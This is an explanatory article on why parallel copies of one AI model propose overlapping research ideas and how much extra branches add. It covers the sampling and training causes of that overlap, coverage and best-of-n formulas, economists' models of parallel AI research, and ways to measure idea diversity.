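# Overlapping ideas among parallel copies of one AI model, and how much extra branches add to research

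## Why copies of one model propose the same research ideas

In automated research, an AI system reads earlier work, proposes an idea, writes and runs the experiment, and decides what to try next. These systems run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. A finished model is a file of numbers, called its weights, so anyone with the file and enough computers can run a thousand copies at once. Laboratories therefore run many copies of one model as a team of researchers, hoping that a larger team will search more widely. The more often the copies propose the same ideas, the less the extra copies widen the search.

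In *AutoScientists*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) ran six agents, all using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, on the same small program for training a language model. Each agent could edit the program, train for five minutes and read a score, but could not see the others' work. Five of the six made the same first improvement within two experiments by halving the batch size, the amount of text the program processes before each update of its weights. About a third of the team's 50 experiments were duplicates. Halving the batch size was a good idea, and it brought the largest single gain in a companion run, but five agents each spent time finding it.

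A *copy* is one running instance of a model. All copies have the same weights, but each has its own context, which is the text it works from, such as instructions, papers, code and earlier results. An *automated researcher* is an AI agent that proposes ideas, runs experiments and decides what to try next. A *branch* is one line of research, made up of an idea and the experiments that follow from it, that runs alongside others. An *idea family* is a group of ideas that use the same basic method, such as self-training (a model learns from its own outputs) or data filtering. *Overlap* is how much ideas from different branches repeat each other. *Coverage* is the share of worthwhile idea families that at least one branch has tried.

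Counting ideas by family matters because copies can implement the same idea in different ways. Gao and colleagues ran their full system three separate times on a program that predicts the effects of protein mutations. All three runs gave the predictor a broader set of outside evidence and applied a nonlinear rescaling to the target values. One run used fifteen sources of evidence and the others used seven each, and each run chose a different rescaling formula.

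### How a model produces an idea

A language model writes a proposal one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it processes everything in its context, including what it has written so far, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is a setting called the temperature. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and starts the next step.

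Suppose three candidate words have scores of 3, 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At a temperature of 2 they are 51%, 31% and 19%, and at 0.5 they are 87%, 12% and 2%. As the temperature approaches zero, the model picks the top candidate every time. Temperature never changes the order of the candidates, which depends on the weights and the context. Users also can't always control the temperature. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) queried 105 models through a commercial routing service, and 47 of the routes ignored a request for temperature zero, including those for every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on.

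Copies of one model draw their proposals from the same probability distribution if they share the same weights, context and sampling settings. The probability of a specific proposal text is the product of its token probabilities, and the probability of an idea family is the sum of the probabilities of every text that expresses the same method. That sum can't be computed in practice, but it has a definite value, which depends only on those three things. The copies draw independently, but they will still often propose the same idea if one family has most of the probability. If a family has an 80% probability, an average of 4.8 out of six copies will propose it first.

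Six people would propose more varied ideas than six copies of one model, and Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) offer a reason in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*. Each person holds a small, idiosyncratic sample of what humanity knows. Asked for a new fitness product, a birdwatcher might suggest a hiking app that follows seasonal migration, an idea unlikely to occur to a sedentary software engineer. Training combines the writing of millions of people into one pool, and every new session of the model draws on the whole pool. In the paper's tests, raising the temperature did not make the model's ideas as varied as people's.

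Deng and colleagues describe another cause, which they call fixation, that occurs within a single session. Each token influences the tokens after it, so a list that opens with a progress-tracking gadget tends to continue with more sensors and analytics. Ten ideas that one copy generates in one session are therefore not independent.

### The published record

With this machinery, a model could in principle spread its probability evenly over a hundred research methods. Its training data may partly explain why its distribution is narrow instead. In pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict a vast body of text, and the text about research is mostly published papers.

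Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that papers give a filtered picture of science because publishing favours positive results and ideas that fit the prevailing theory. In their running example, the search for solid electrolytes for batteries, research groups have screened some candidate materials and dropped them without reporting it. The literature is therefore full of a few familiar families, such as LLZO and NASICON, and contains very little about the dead ends. Bisht and colleagues expect a model's hypotheses to cluster on the familiar families. To show the value of unreported results, they cite a 2016 study by Raccuglia and colleagues, in which a machine-learning model that had learned from unpublished failed syntheses chose reaction conditions better than experienced chemists did.

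That is a prediction, and direct measurements are scarce. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest. Using the public training text of the OLMo models, it found that models' judgments of how popular things are track how often those things appear in that text more closely than they track popularity on Wikipedia. In programming, *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) found that models strongly default to Python and to widely used libraries. Neither study concerns research methods.

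Word frequency in text also explains little of why one answer dominates, though it helps to decide which answers models give at all. Parikh asked the 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories, eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the trees and carrot 92% of the vegetables. Among all the answers the models gave in a category, the top one was the most common word in general text in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but it came up only 4 times in 828 answers. If the models had chosen among these answers in proportion to word frequency, the top answer would have had an average share of 12%. Its actual share was 63%.

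### Post-training

After pre-training, a model only continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually in three steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference optimisation then trains it on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the better one. Reinforcement learning rewards answers that pass a check or score well with raters.

Researchers first suspected that the later steps of training caused this overlap. Kirk and colleagues reported in 2023 that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced the variety of a model's outputs, and their paper became the usual reference for the effect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes one plausible mechanism, which is that human raters tend to favour whichever of two equally correct answers the original model rates as more likely. Even a reward that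 matched the raters' preferences perfectly would therefore push a model toward conventional answers.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) finds that much of the narrowing happens earlier in training. The study used Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released a checkpoint after every training stage. It drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, from summarising news to writing stories, and measured the average distance in meaning between answers to the same prompt. The figures below give the change at each stage as a percentage of the pre-trained model's variety.

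| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

The Think version was trained on about 2.3 million worked answers from two other models. Instruct started from Think's fine-tuned checkpoint and was trained further on answers from a broader mix of sources. It regained some of the variety, but preference optimisation then removed it again. The stage at which variety is lost thus depends on the training data as well as the method. RL-Zero kept most of its variety but solved between 50% and 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, against 93% for Think.

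Some of the lost variety was variety in mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, less than a tenth of the loss remained on one coding benchmark, but 83% remained on a test of following instructions. Research proposals have no answer key, so it is hard to know which of these cases they resemble. In story writing, the Think version's range of words and phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on their scale, while the distance in meaning between its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone who judges a batch of proposals by reading through them could therefore mistake varied wording for varied ideas.

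Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuning creates the narrowness or only brings it out. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) fine-tuned a pre-trained Llama model on about a thousand examples, 30 of which taught it the format of a metaphor without covering any of the five topics they would test. The model still favoured particular images for most of those topics. Adding a single training example that repeated the model's existing favourite raised that image to between 48% and 92% of its metaphors. After a single example that called time a sandwich, the model still called time a river, and it took five to seven repetitions for the model to adopt an image that odd. The effect also appeared without fine-tuning. When a chatty assistant's opening phrase came before the request, the pre-trained Llama wrote that time is a river 87% of the time.

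Parikh's data fit this account. In four pre-trained models, three Olmo and Tülu models and one from another family, the answer that eventually became most common already ranked first among the most popular answers in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. In the larger Olmo model, fine-tuning then raised that answer's share of actual answers from 23% to 54%, and the later training stages barely changed it.

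Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, put more of the blame on the fine-tuning data, which they say pulls the model away from the breadth of pre-training and toward a narrow set of texts. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* goes further and reports that fine-tuning can either increase or decrease variety to match the target data, and that some models start out more varied than that data. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Fortier and colleagues used a thousand examples and one probe task and did not test large shifts in the data, while the Olmo fine-tuning sets had millions of examples. Most likely, pre-training gives the model a short list of favoured answers, and the breadth of the post-training data determines how strongly the model concentrates on the top ones. All of these experiments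 used stories, metaphors, sums and single words. None traced research ideas through the stages of training, so applying the findings to automated researchers is an inference, though the six agents and their batch size make it easy to believe.

### What makes copies diverge

The simplest reason copies drift apart is chance. An unlikely word early in a proposal becomes part of the context and influences everything after it, so the fixation that narrows one copy's ideas can also keep two copies on different ideas. Gao and colleagues ran their full system on the language-model training program three times from an identical start. One run worked on the optimiser's inner iterations and short attention windows, another on learning rates, and the third on batch size and the way the program encodes word positions. The score went from 0.998 to about 0.978 in all three runs, and the final scores were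 within 0.002 of one another.

Giving copies different contexts has a stronger effect, provided the contexts differ in subject matter and not only in wording. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) found that pre-trained models respond quite differently to differently worded versions of a request, but that after supervised fine-tuning the versions all lead to much the same distribution of answers. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, write over a thousand proposals in the field of automated research. The proposals covered 36 types of task when every copy received only a description of the field, 39 when every copy received the same map of the field's most common tasks and methods, and 125 when each copy received its own topic. Papers that human researchers published in the field in 2026 covered 200. The map increased variety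 less than the separate topics did, even though it held far more information than a single topic. Different reading lists would probably also make the ideas more varied, since *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) found that AI-generated ideas stay closer to their starting papers than later human work does (an average distance of 0.322 against 0.410), even under instructions to be novel.

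Experimental results change each copy's context as the work goes on. Two training runs of the same program return slightly different scores, so one copy may keep a change that another throws away, and from then on they are improving different programs. In the six-copy experiment, the agents that made further progress after their shared first move followed separate paths. Results can also lead copies to the same idea. In the companion run, where teams could read a common log but not discuss it, several teams drew the same diagnosis from the log and arrived at the halved batch size again.

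Whether the branches produce different ideas and whether those differences improve the results are separate questions. In the six-copy experiment, the copies took separate paths, but no agent could combine the improvements in the resulting programs. Zhong and colleagues found that assigning topics more than tripled the range of tasks but barely changed the share of human researchers' ideas that the proposals matched.

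## Calculating what extra branches are worth

A laboratory can use a team of copies to try as many methods as possible, to find one very good result, or to pool the copies' judgements into a single answer. An extra branch is worth a different amount in each case. A short formula estimates that amount, given a rough estimate of how alike the copies are.

### How many idea families a team reaches

Suppose that each copy proposes one idea, and that the idea falls in family i with probability p_i. One copy misses the family with probability 1 − p_i. If n copies propose independently, all of them miss it with probability (1 − p_i)^n, and at least one reaches it with probability 1 − (1 − p_i)^n. Adding these up over all families gives the number that the team reaches on average:

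E(n) = Σ_i [1 − (1 − p_i)^n]

If a field has eleven equally likely families, nine copies reach about 6.3 of them on average, because some copies pick the same family by chance. If one family instead has a probability of 60% and the other ten have 4% each, nine copies almost certainly reach the 60% family and have a 31% chance of reaching each of the others, for an average of about 4.1 families. In this second case, it takes about nineteen copies to reach 6.3 families, and ninety copies reach about 10.7.

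All the other ideas are repeats. In the lopsided field, repeats make up 55% of the ideas from nine copies and 88% of the ideas from ninety. *Share More, Search Less* (2026), a paper on models that reason along several parallel paths, splits the paths' findings in the same way. The sum of each path's findings equals the pooled knowledge plus the repeats, so a repeated discovery raises the sum but not the pooled knowledge.

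After n copies, the next one adds Σ_i p_i (1 − p_i)^n new families on average. In the lopsided field, the tenth copy adds an average of 0.28 new families and the ninetieth adds 0.01. If each copy costs $1,000 in computing, the laboratory pays about $3,600 per new family at the tenth copy and about $95,000 at the ninetieth.

Reaching every family takes even more copies. The chance that a team of n copies misses at least one family is at most the sum of (1 − p_i)^n over all families. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) proves this bound for the coupon collector's problem, the puzzle of how many packets someone must buy to complete a set. By this bound, 57 copies are enough for a 95% chance of reaching all eleven families in the even field, and 130 are enough in the lopsided one.

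The formula assumes that the copies choose ideas independently with the same probabilities, and it counts every family as equally valuable. A laboratory can estimate the probabilities by asking for a few hundred proposals, which cost far less than experiments, and counting how many fall in each family. The formula also gives a baseline for real teams. A team that reaches fewer families than the formula predicts is clustering more than independent copies would, and one that reaches more is spreading out. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) made this comparison for words. After 500 rounds, its systems of several models had used an average of 3,572 different words, compared with 3,382 for independent draws at the same word frequencies.

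Coordinating the copies' draws helps little if each copy's probabilities stay the same. *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) shows that, however a system arranges its draws, the chance that at least one succeeds can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. With ten draws, coordination raises that chance by at most 0.35 over independent draws, and it reaches that maximum only when each draw has a one-in-ten chance of success. In the lopsided field, perfectly arranged draws would raise the average for nine copies from 4.1 families to 4.6. Telling each copy to work on a different family changes the probabilities, and nine copies that follow such instructions reach nine families.

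### Rare ideas and absent ideas

About 3,000 copies would have a 95% chance of reaching a rare family with a probability of 0.1%, which takes a lot of computation but is possible. If the probability is zero, the chance that all n copies miss the family, (1 − p_i)^n, is one however many copies run. The formula that turns a model's scores into token probabilities never gives exactly zero, although some sampling settings cut off the least likely tokens. But a family with a probability of one in a billion would need about three billion copies for the same 95% chance, so a laboratory can call it absent. An absent idea is one kind of *shared blind spot*, an idea or an error that every copy misses.

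A list of what the copies proposed doesn't show whether a missing family of ideas is rare or one the copies would never propose. If none of ninety copies proposes it, its probability per copy could be anywhere from zero to 3.3% (at 95% confidence). The distinction matters when deciding whether to pay for more copies, because they will eventually find a rare idea, while finding an absent one requires changing the copies' instructions, reading or weights.

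Averages can also hide absent ideas. Suppose a laboratory runs many projects, and a single branch succeeds 10% of the time on average. If every project had the same 10% chance, 22 branches on a project would succeed at least once about 90% of the time. But if half of the projects had a 20% chance and the other half had none because the idea they need is absent, the average would still be 10%, and the share of projects that succeed would stay below 50% however many branches the laboratory added. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that in general, whenever the chance of success varies between problems, using the average chance in the formula overstates what repeated attempts achieve.

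A curve fitted to past results has the same weakness. *AIRA_2* (2026), a study of a system in which AI subagents do research in parallel, fitted one formula to performance across different numbers of subagents and lengths of time. The formula closely matched the results it was fitted to, which showed diminishing gains from adding subagents or time. But it also rises toward a perfect score as the number of subagents grows, which can't happen on a task that needs an idea none of them would have. The formula is probably a good guide to the effect of doubling the number of subagents within the tested range, but a poor guide if the number is multiplied by a hundred.

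### The best result of many branches

Often a laboratory doesn't care how many families it has tried, only how good its best result is. The usual model treats each branch's result as a draw from a normal distribution. Part of the result is common to all branches, for example because every copy starts from the same mediocre plan, and part belongs to the branch alone. The correlation ρ is the share of the variance that comes from the common part. In units of one standard deviation, the result of branch j is

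X_j = sqrt(ρ) × Z_0 + sqrt(1 − ρ) × Z_j

where Z_0 and all the Z_j are independent standard normal draws. Picking the best branch means picking the largest Z_j. The common part Z_0 is the same whichever branch wins, and it averages zero, so the expected gain over an average branch is

G(n) = sqrt(1 − ρ) × m_n

where m_n is the expected maximum of n independent standard normal draws, about 1.54 for ten draws and 2.51 for a hundred. Biau (2026), in *The Random Analyst*, derives this for a data analyst who tries many analyses and reports the most favourable one, and points out that the common part "cannot be amplified by selecting".

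If branches average 70 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 4, the best of 100 independent branches would score about 80. At ρ = 0.5, the best of 100 would score about 77. The correlation removes less than a third of the gain over the average score, but 16 independent branches would do as well. At ρ = 0.9, the best of 100 branches would score slightly lower than the best of three independent ones.

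The calculation depends on which standard deviation is used. The spread among branches of a single project already leaves out the part they have in common, so it should be multiplied by m_n directly. The spread across many projects includes that part, so it should also be multiplied by sqrt(1 − ρ).

In practice, the gain from extra branches depends on the task. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents working in parallel beat a single agent on three of four tasks, and by 21% on one of them. They brought no gain on the fourth task, improving a small program that trains a language model. Under the formula, four independent branches should gain about one standard deviation. A gain of zero therefore means that the branches had nearly the same score, either because they did the same things or because different changes happened to be worth about the same. The second explanation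 is plausible, since Gao and colleagues' three runs on a similar program reached nearly the same score through different changes.

The formula also assumes that the laboratory can recognise the best branch. Biau works out the expected gain when one quantity decides the winner but another matters. If the two have a correlation of r and the candidates are independent, the winner's expected gain on the quantity that matters is r × m_n. With a score that has a correlation of 0.5 with real quality, the highest-scoring of 100 independent branches gains 1.25 standard deviations in quality on average, instead of 2.51. A better test for choosing among the branches would then be worth more than many extra branches.

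### Averages and votes

Copies can also pool their judgements, for instance by voting on which proposal to fund or by averaging their estimates of how well a method will work. For this the relevant number is how many independent voters n correlated ones are worth. The variance of an average of n independent estimates is σ²/n. When every pair has correlation ρ, each pair also contributes a covariance, and the variance rises to (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ). The effective number is therefore

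n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Survey statisticians have long used this correction for people from the same household, who tend to answer alike. As n grows, n_eff approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.5, a hundred copies are equivalent to about two independent voters. At ρ = 0.1 the limit is ten, and Bay and Yearick calculate that the tenth sample adds about 0.25 of an independent sample and the hundredth adds less than 0.01.

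The table compares the two uses at ρ = 0.5.

| Branches | Gain of the best branch, in standard deviations | Independent branches with the same gain | Effective number for an average or vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | between 4 and 5 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 16 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 56 | 2.0 |

Averaging the branches' results cancels their differences but leaves what they have in common, including any common error. After the first few copies, there is little left to cancel. A search keeps only the best result, so adding branches always somewhat improves the chance of an exceptional one.

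Bay and Yearick use records of language models that attempted the same problems many times to show the gap between getting at least one right answer and picking the right answer by vote, where the most common answer wins. One Llama model made 10,000 attempts at each of a set of school mathematics problems. At least one attempt was right on practically every problem, but the vote was right on only 87% of them. A smaller model made 256 attempts at each of 500 harder problems. At least one attempt was right on 88% of them, but the vote was right on only 45%, and its accuracy barely changed after about 64 attempts. When a model's most likely answer is wrong, more votes make that answer more likely to win.

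The search figures assume a checker that recognizes the right answer. A training program that returns a score comes close to that, so the first two formulas suit teams that run experiments. Teams choosing between untested proposals can often use only the vote.

*Odds Law* (2026) proves that if every voter is more likely right than wrong in every situation, majority voting converges on the truth, and correlation only slows it down. The lasting errors come from situations where the committee's members are less than 50% likely to be right. How often the vote fails this way depends on the correlation, ρ, and measured values vary widely. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) found correlations of roughly 0.24 to 0.85 between open-weight models from different families. If each voter is right 80% of the time, a majority vote with an unlimited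 number of voters would be wrong about 4% of the time at the low end of that range and 18% at the high end.

The value of ρ depends on which problems it is averaged over. Bay and Yearick found a correlation of 0.4 to 0.6 between attempts when they pooled many problems, since hard problems are hard for every attempt, but almost none between attempts at one fixed problem. A value of ρ for research branches therefore describes a range of projects and can't be measured from a single one. The ceiling of 1/ρ also assumes that all pairs are about equally alike, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a study of language models as judges, warns against treating it as a general bound. A laboratory that measures ρ among ten copies of one model knows the ceiling for adding more copies of that model, but adding a different kind of judge could raise it.

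### When a duplicate is useful

The first formula gives a repeated idea no value, which sometimes undervalues it. A sound idea can fail because a copy implemented it badly. If each attempt works with a probability of 40%, three separate attempts have a 78% chance of at least one success. Results are also noisy, and averaging two runs of the same experiment with fresh randomness gives 29% less uncertainty than one run. The benefit falls quickly, and a fifth run reduces the remaining uncertainty by only 11%. When five agents in Gao and colleagues' team halved the batch size, the second gave a useful confirmation and the fifth added very little.

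The winner of a large search needs a second run more than any other result, because a branch can win by luck. Biau gives an example of 2,981 candidate analyses that all estimate an effect whose true size is zero. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.1, and the highest is about 0.35 on average. If a second study repeats the whole search on new data, it will almost certainly pick a different analysis but report nearly the same false effect, because the size of that effect depends on the size of the search. So if two teams of copies each report a 3% improvement, their agreement may not be evidence that the improvement is real.

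A duplicate is useful when it reruns the winning branch on data that played no part in choosing it. Biau shows that this removes the selection bias as the sample grows, so long as nobody keeps using the same held-back data to choose the next analysis. Accidental duplicates are a poor substitute because they cluster around the ideas the model favours, while a planned replication can test the few results the team is about to build on. A rerun by another copy will catch a chance result, but it may repeat a mistake that all copies make.

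### Economists' models of parallel research

Economists have a related formula for whole fields. They take the speed of progress to be proportional to N^λ, where N is the number of researchers working at the same time. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the speed of progress. A lower λ represents the "stepping on toes" effect, in which adding more people in parallel brings diminishing returns. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, uses λ = 0.6.

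Forethought applies this to a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. In the model, half of software progress comes from cognitive work and half from computing power for experiments, so the exponent on the number of copies is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Forethought considers 0.15 to 0.6 plausible. Having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress 2.8 times, while thinking 30 times as fast speeds it up 5.5 times, because faster thinking doesn't add overlapping work. Together they make progress about 15 times as fast. Forethought says its results rest heavily on guesswork.

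An exponent of 0.6 turns 10, 100 and 1,000 researchers into about 4, 16 and 63 effective researchers. These figures are close to the 4 or 5, 16 and 56 independent branches in the table for a correlation of 0.5. The match is partly luck, since the exponent describes the speed of a field and the best-branch formula describes the best result of a single round. Still, a forecaster who uses 0.6 for copies is treating them roughly like branches with a correlation of 0.5.

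Extra branches are worth more in other models. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a toy example that starts with one AI researcher writing a paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same hardware can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the pair finish in a month and a half, compared with two months for the first doubling, so progress accelerates. In this example, all the researchers are equally productive and none of their papers overlap.

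Suppose instead that a third of the pair's papers are repeats, the same share as in the six-agent team's experiments. The pair must then write 4.5 papers to get three new ones, which takes 2.25 months, longer than the first doubling took. If the share of repeats stays at a third, later doublings still get faster, so the repeats cause only a one-off delay. If the share grows with the team, as it does in the lopsided field, the acceleration can stop unless new families keep appearing. The forecast therefore depends on how overlap changes with team size, which the toy example leaves out.

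*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes diminishing returns but still counts each extra copy as an extra researcher, whatever ideas it has. It treats efficiency gains as growth in the number of AI researchers, and finds that capability gains alone can't sustain exponential growth, because the number of researchers then stays fixed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sets the exponent at 0.75, with the caveat that a growing AI population might do the easily divided work first. The remaining work would then be harder to share out, so the exponent would fall as the population grew.

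Trammell (2026), an economist at the research group Epoch AI, questions the shape of the formula in the paper *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Two identical factories produce twice as many robots as one, but two teams that write the same paper produce only one paper's worth of knowledge. Anyone can reuse an idea without using it up, so Trammell argues that "the repeated work will be mostly worthless". With any fixed exponent above zero, enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast, which Trammell finds implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements, and some of that work has to be done in sequence.

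Trammell therefore puts a ceiling on how much research effort a field can use at once. The ceiling depends on parallelization technology, Trammell's term for the tools that divide work among researchers and combine the results. If the ceiling rises as fast as the number of researchers, the standard forecasts still hold. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than the technology frontier, an explosion comes later. If it rises more slowly than the frontier, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

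These forecasts are hard to apply to copies of one model. Trammell argues that even if every instance of a model were as clever as Einstein, their biases would be highly correlated, and that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Bohr together. Adding Bohr changes the probabilities p_i in the formulas above, while adding another Einstein only raises n.

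The main reply is that AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with identical weights and contexts, and they can read each other's code and experiment logs without years of training. In its 2025 forecast, Forethought suggests that copies might exchange internal activations directly, and guesses that better coordination could be worth a factor of 3 to 10. Trammell accepts much of this and expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work at once. Trammell also expects that fine-tuning could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, but thinks a ceiling would remain even after a large jump.

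The formulas partly support both sides. Coordination can raise the number of families from 4.1 to nine if it sends copies to different places, and it can stop a team from running the same experiment a fifth time. It can't shorten a chain of experiments that each depend on the last, and sharing logs doesn't by itself supply an idea that no copy would have. Trammell considers the size of the ceiling an open empirical question that researchers have barely studied. In one proposed test, researchers would give increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for a fixed period, and record the point at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

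## Measuring how much ideas overlap

The formulas for how much extra branches add require an estimate of how similar the copies' ideas are. To get one, a laboratory collects a few hundred proposals under identical conditions, decides what counts as the same idea, calculates several measures of overlap and compares the results with a baseline. The calculations are easy, and most published disputes are about the other steps.

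### Collecting ideas and choosing a unit

Each copy should start from a fresh context with the same instructions, reading, tools and sampling settings. It should propose only one idea, because ideas from a single session are not independent.

When the comparison includes people, differences in writing style or topic can look like differences in ideas. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) controlled for both when comparing an AI agent with 49 researchers in natural language processing. The agent and the researchers received the same topic description, template and example, and the agent wrote an idea on whichever of the seven topics each researcher chose. A language model then rewrote every idea in a single style, and one author checked that the human ideas had kept their content. In a small trial, expert judges then tried to tell the AI ideas from the human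 ones and were right half the time, no better than guessing.

Gibberish raises most measures of variety, so a laboratory should also discard broken outputs and report how many it discarded. In Tang and Yang's study, about 6% of 232,800 runs produced no valid idea.

The amount of overlap measured can depend on what is counted. For example, Gao and colleagues' three protein runs count as three different proposals but one method. Families are the right unit for judging coverage, while methods are better for finding branches that run the same experiment.

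*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) separates three properties that people call diversity. Variety is the number of categories in a set, balance is how evenly the items are spread across them, and disparity is how much the categories differ from one another. None of the 21 measures tested in the paper was best for all three, so several are worth calculating.

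### Five measures

The simplest measure is the number of ideas left after removing duplicates. With large sets, researchers usually find the duplicates with embeddings. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a text, produced by a model that places texts with similar meaning close together. The standard way to compare two embeddings a and b is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated:

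cos(a, b) = Σ a_i b_i / (sqrt(Σ a_i²) × sqrt(Σ b_i²))

Si and colleagues had an agent write 4,000 ideas per topic. The agent saw the titles of its earlier ideas and was told not to repeat them. The researchers counted two ideas as duplicates if their similarity exceeded 0.8, a threshold they chose by inspecting pairs. About 5% of the ideas remained after they removed duplicates. That share depends on the threshold. It also depends on how many ideas the agent writes, because later ideas have more earlier ones they could repeat.

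*Shannon entropy* measures how evenly ideas spread over families. If p_k is the share of ideas in family k, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ_k p_k log2 p_k

Suppose nine agents propose ideas from three families, split 7, 1 and 1. The large family contributes 0.28 bits to the entropy H and each of the others contributes 0.35, for a total of 0.99 bits. If all nine ideas come from different families, H is log2 9, or 3.17 bits. Raising 2 to the power H gives the effective number of families, which is about 2 in the first case and 9 in the second. Researchers who follow a team of agents over time call a fall in H *entropy collapse*.

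Small samples understate entropy because they miss rare families. The lopsided field from the previous section, with one family at 60% and ten at 4% each, has a true entropy of 2.3 bits, but samples of nine ideas from it average about 1.6 bits. Comparisons should therefore use sets of equal size.

*Mean pairwise distance* needs no families. It is the average dissimilarity between all pairs in a set of n ideas:

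D = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ_{i<j} (1 − cos(x_i, x_j))

Tang and Yang used this measure with a human baseline. For each AI idea, they randomly drew one human paper from those the agents had started from, so the two sets were the same size. The average distance was 0.554 between the AI ideas and 0.599 between the human papers. This gap is hard to interpret because an average doesn't show how the ideas are grouped. Five copies of one idea and four copies of an unrelated one have an average distance of 0.56. Nine different ideas that are all 0.56 apart have the same average.

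Su and colleagues advise against mean pairwise distance, the most common of these measures. They built series of sentence sets from Wikipedia in which only variety, balance or disparity changed, and checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly. Several measures ranked them more accurately than mean pairwise distance on all three properties, and the results for mean pairwise distance also changed with the embedding model. Each set contained 10,000 single sentences, so the findings may not carry over exactly to a few hundred research proposals. It is also useful to measure the average distance from each idea to its nearest neighbour, which is zero for the two groups above and 0.56 for the nine separate ideas.

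The *Vendi score*, which Friedman and Dieng (2022) introduced, estimates the number of distinct items in a set directly from their similarities. The calculation starts with a table K of the similarity between every pair of ideas, with ones on the diagonal. The next step is to find the eigenvalues λ_i of K/n, which add up to one and describe how far the ideas vary in separate directions. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

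VS = exp(−Σ_i λ_i ln λ_i)

If all pairs have the same similarity s, one eigenvalue is (1 + (n − 1)s)/n and the other n − 1 are each (1 − s)/n. Ten ideas with a uniform similarity of 0.72 have one eigenvalue of 0.748, nine of 0.028, and a Vendi score of about 3.1. With a similarity of 0.64, the eigenvalues are 0.676 and 0.036, and the score is about 3.8. Both similarities come from an experiment by Bisht and colleagues on hypotheses from twelve models. The score also distinguishes the two sets of nine ideas that had the same mean distance. It is 2.0 for the set that forms two groups and 5.6 for the set of nine separate ideas.

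The Vendi score is closely related to entropy. If ideas have a similarity of 1 within a family and 0 across families, it equals the effective number of families, so the 7, 1, 1 split again gives about 2. Ecologists measure species diversity with effective numbers of this kind, called Hill numbers. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) shows how to calculate them from a similarity table without knowing how common each species is. Like entropy, the Vendi score rises with the size of the set. A hundred ideas with a uniform similarity of 0.72 score about 6.4, about twice the score of ten such ideas.

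The last measure is the curve of new families against ideas sampled. If n_k of the n ideas fall in family k, a random subset of m ideas contains on average

S(m) = Σ_k [1 − C(n − n_k, m) / C(n, m)]

families, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For the 7, 1, 1 split, the curve gives one family at one idea, 1.7 at three, 2.3 at six and 3 at nine. The ninth idea adds 0.22 families on average, which equals the share of ideas that are alone in their family. That share is also a standard estimate of the chance that a tenth idea would open a new family. Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026), in *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, use similar curves to find how few ideas one method of generation needs to match the variety of another method's 150.

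A flat curve means that more copies under the same conditions will find little new, but it doesn't show which families of ideas are missing. Measuring coverage requires a list from outside the team. Tang and Yang made one from the most frequent 10% of keywords in the following year's papers and counted how many appeared in the AI ideas.

### A test case: *Artificial Hivemind*

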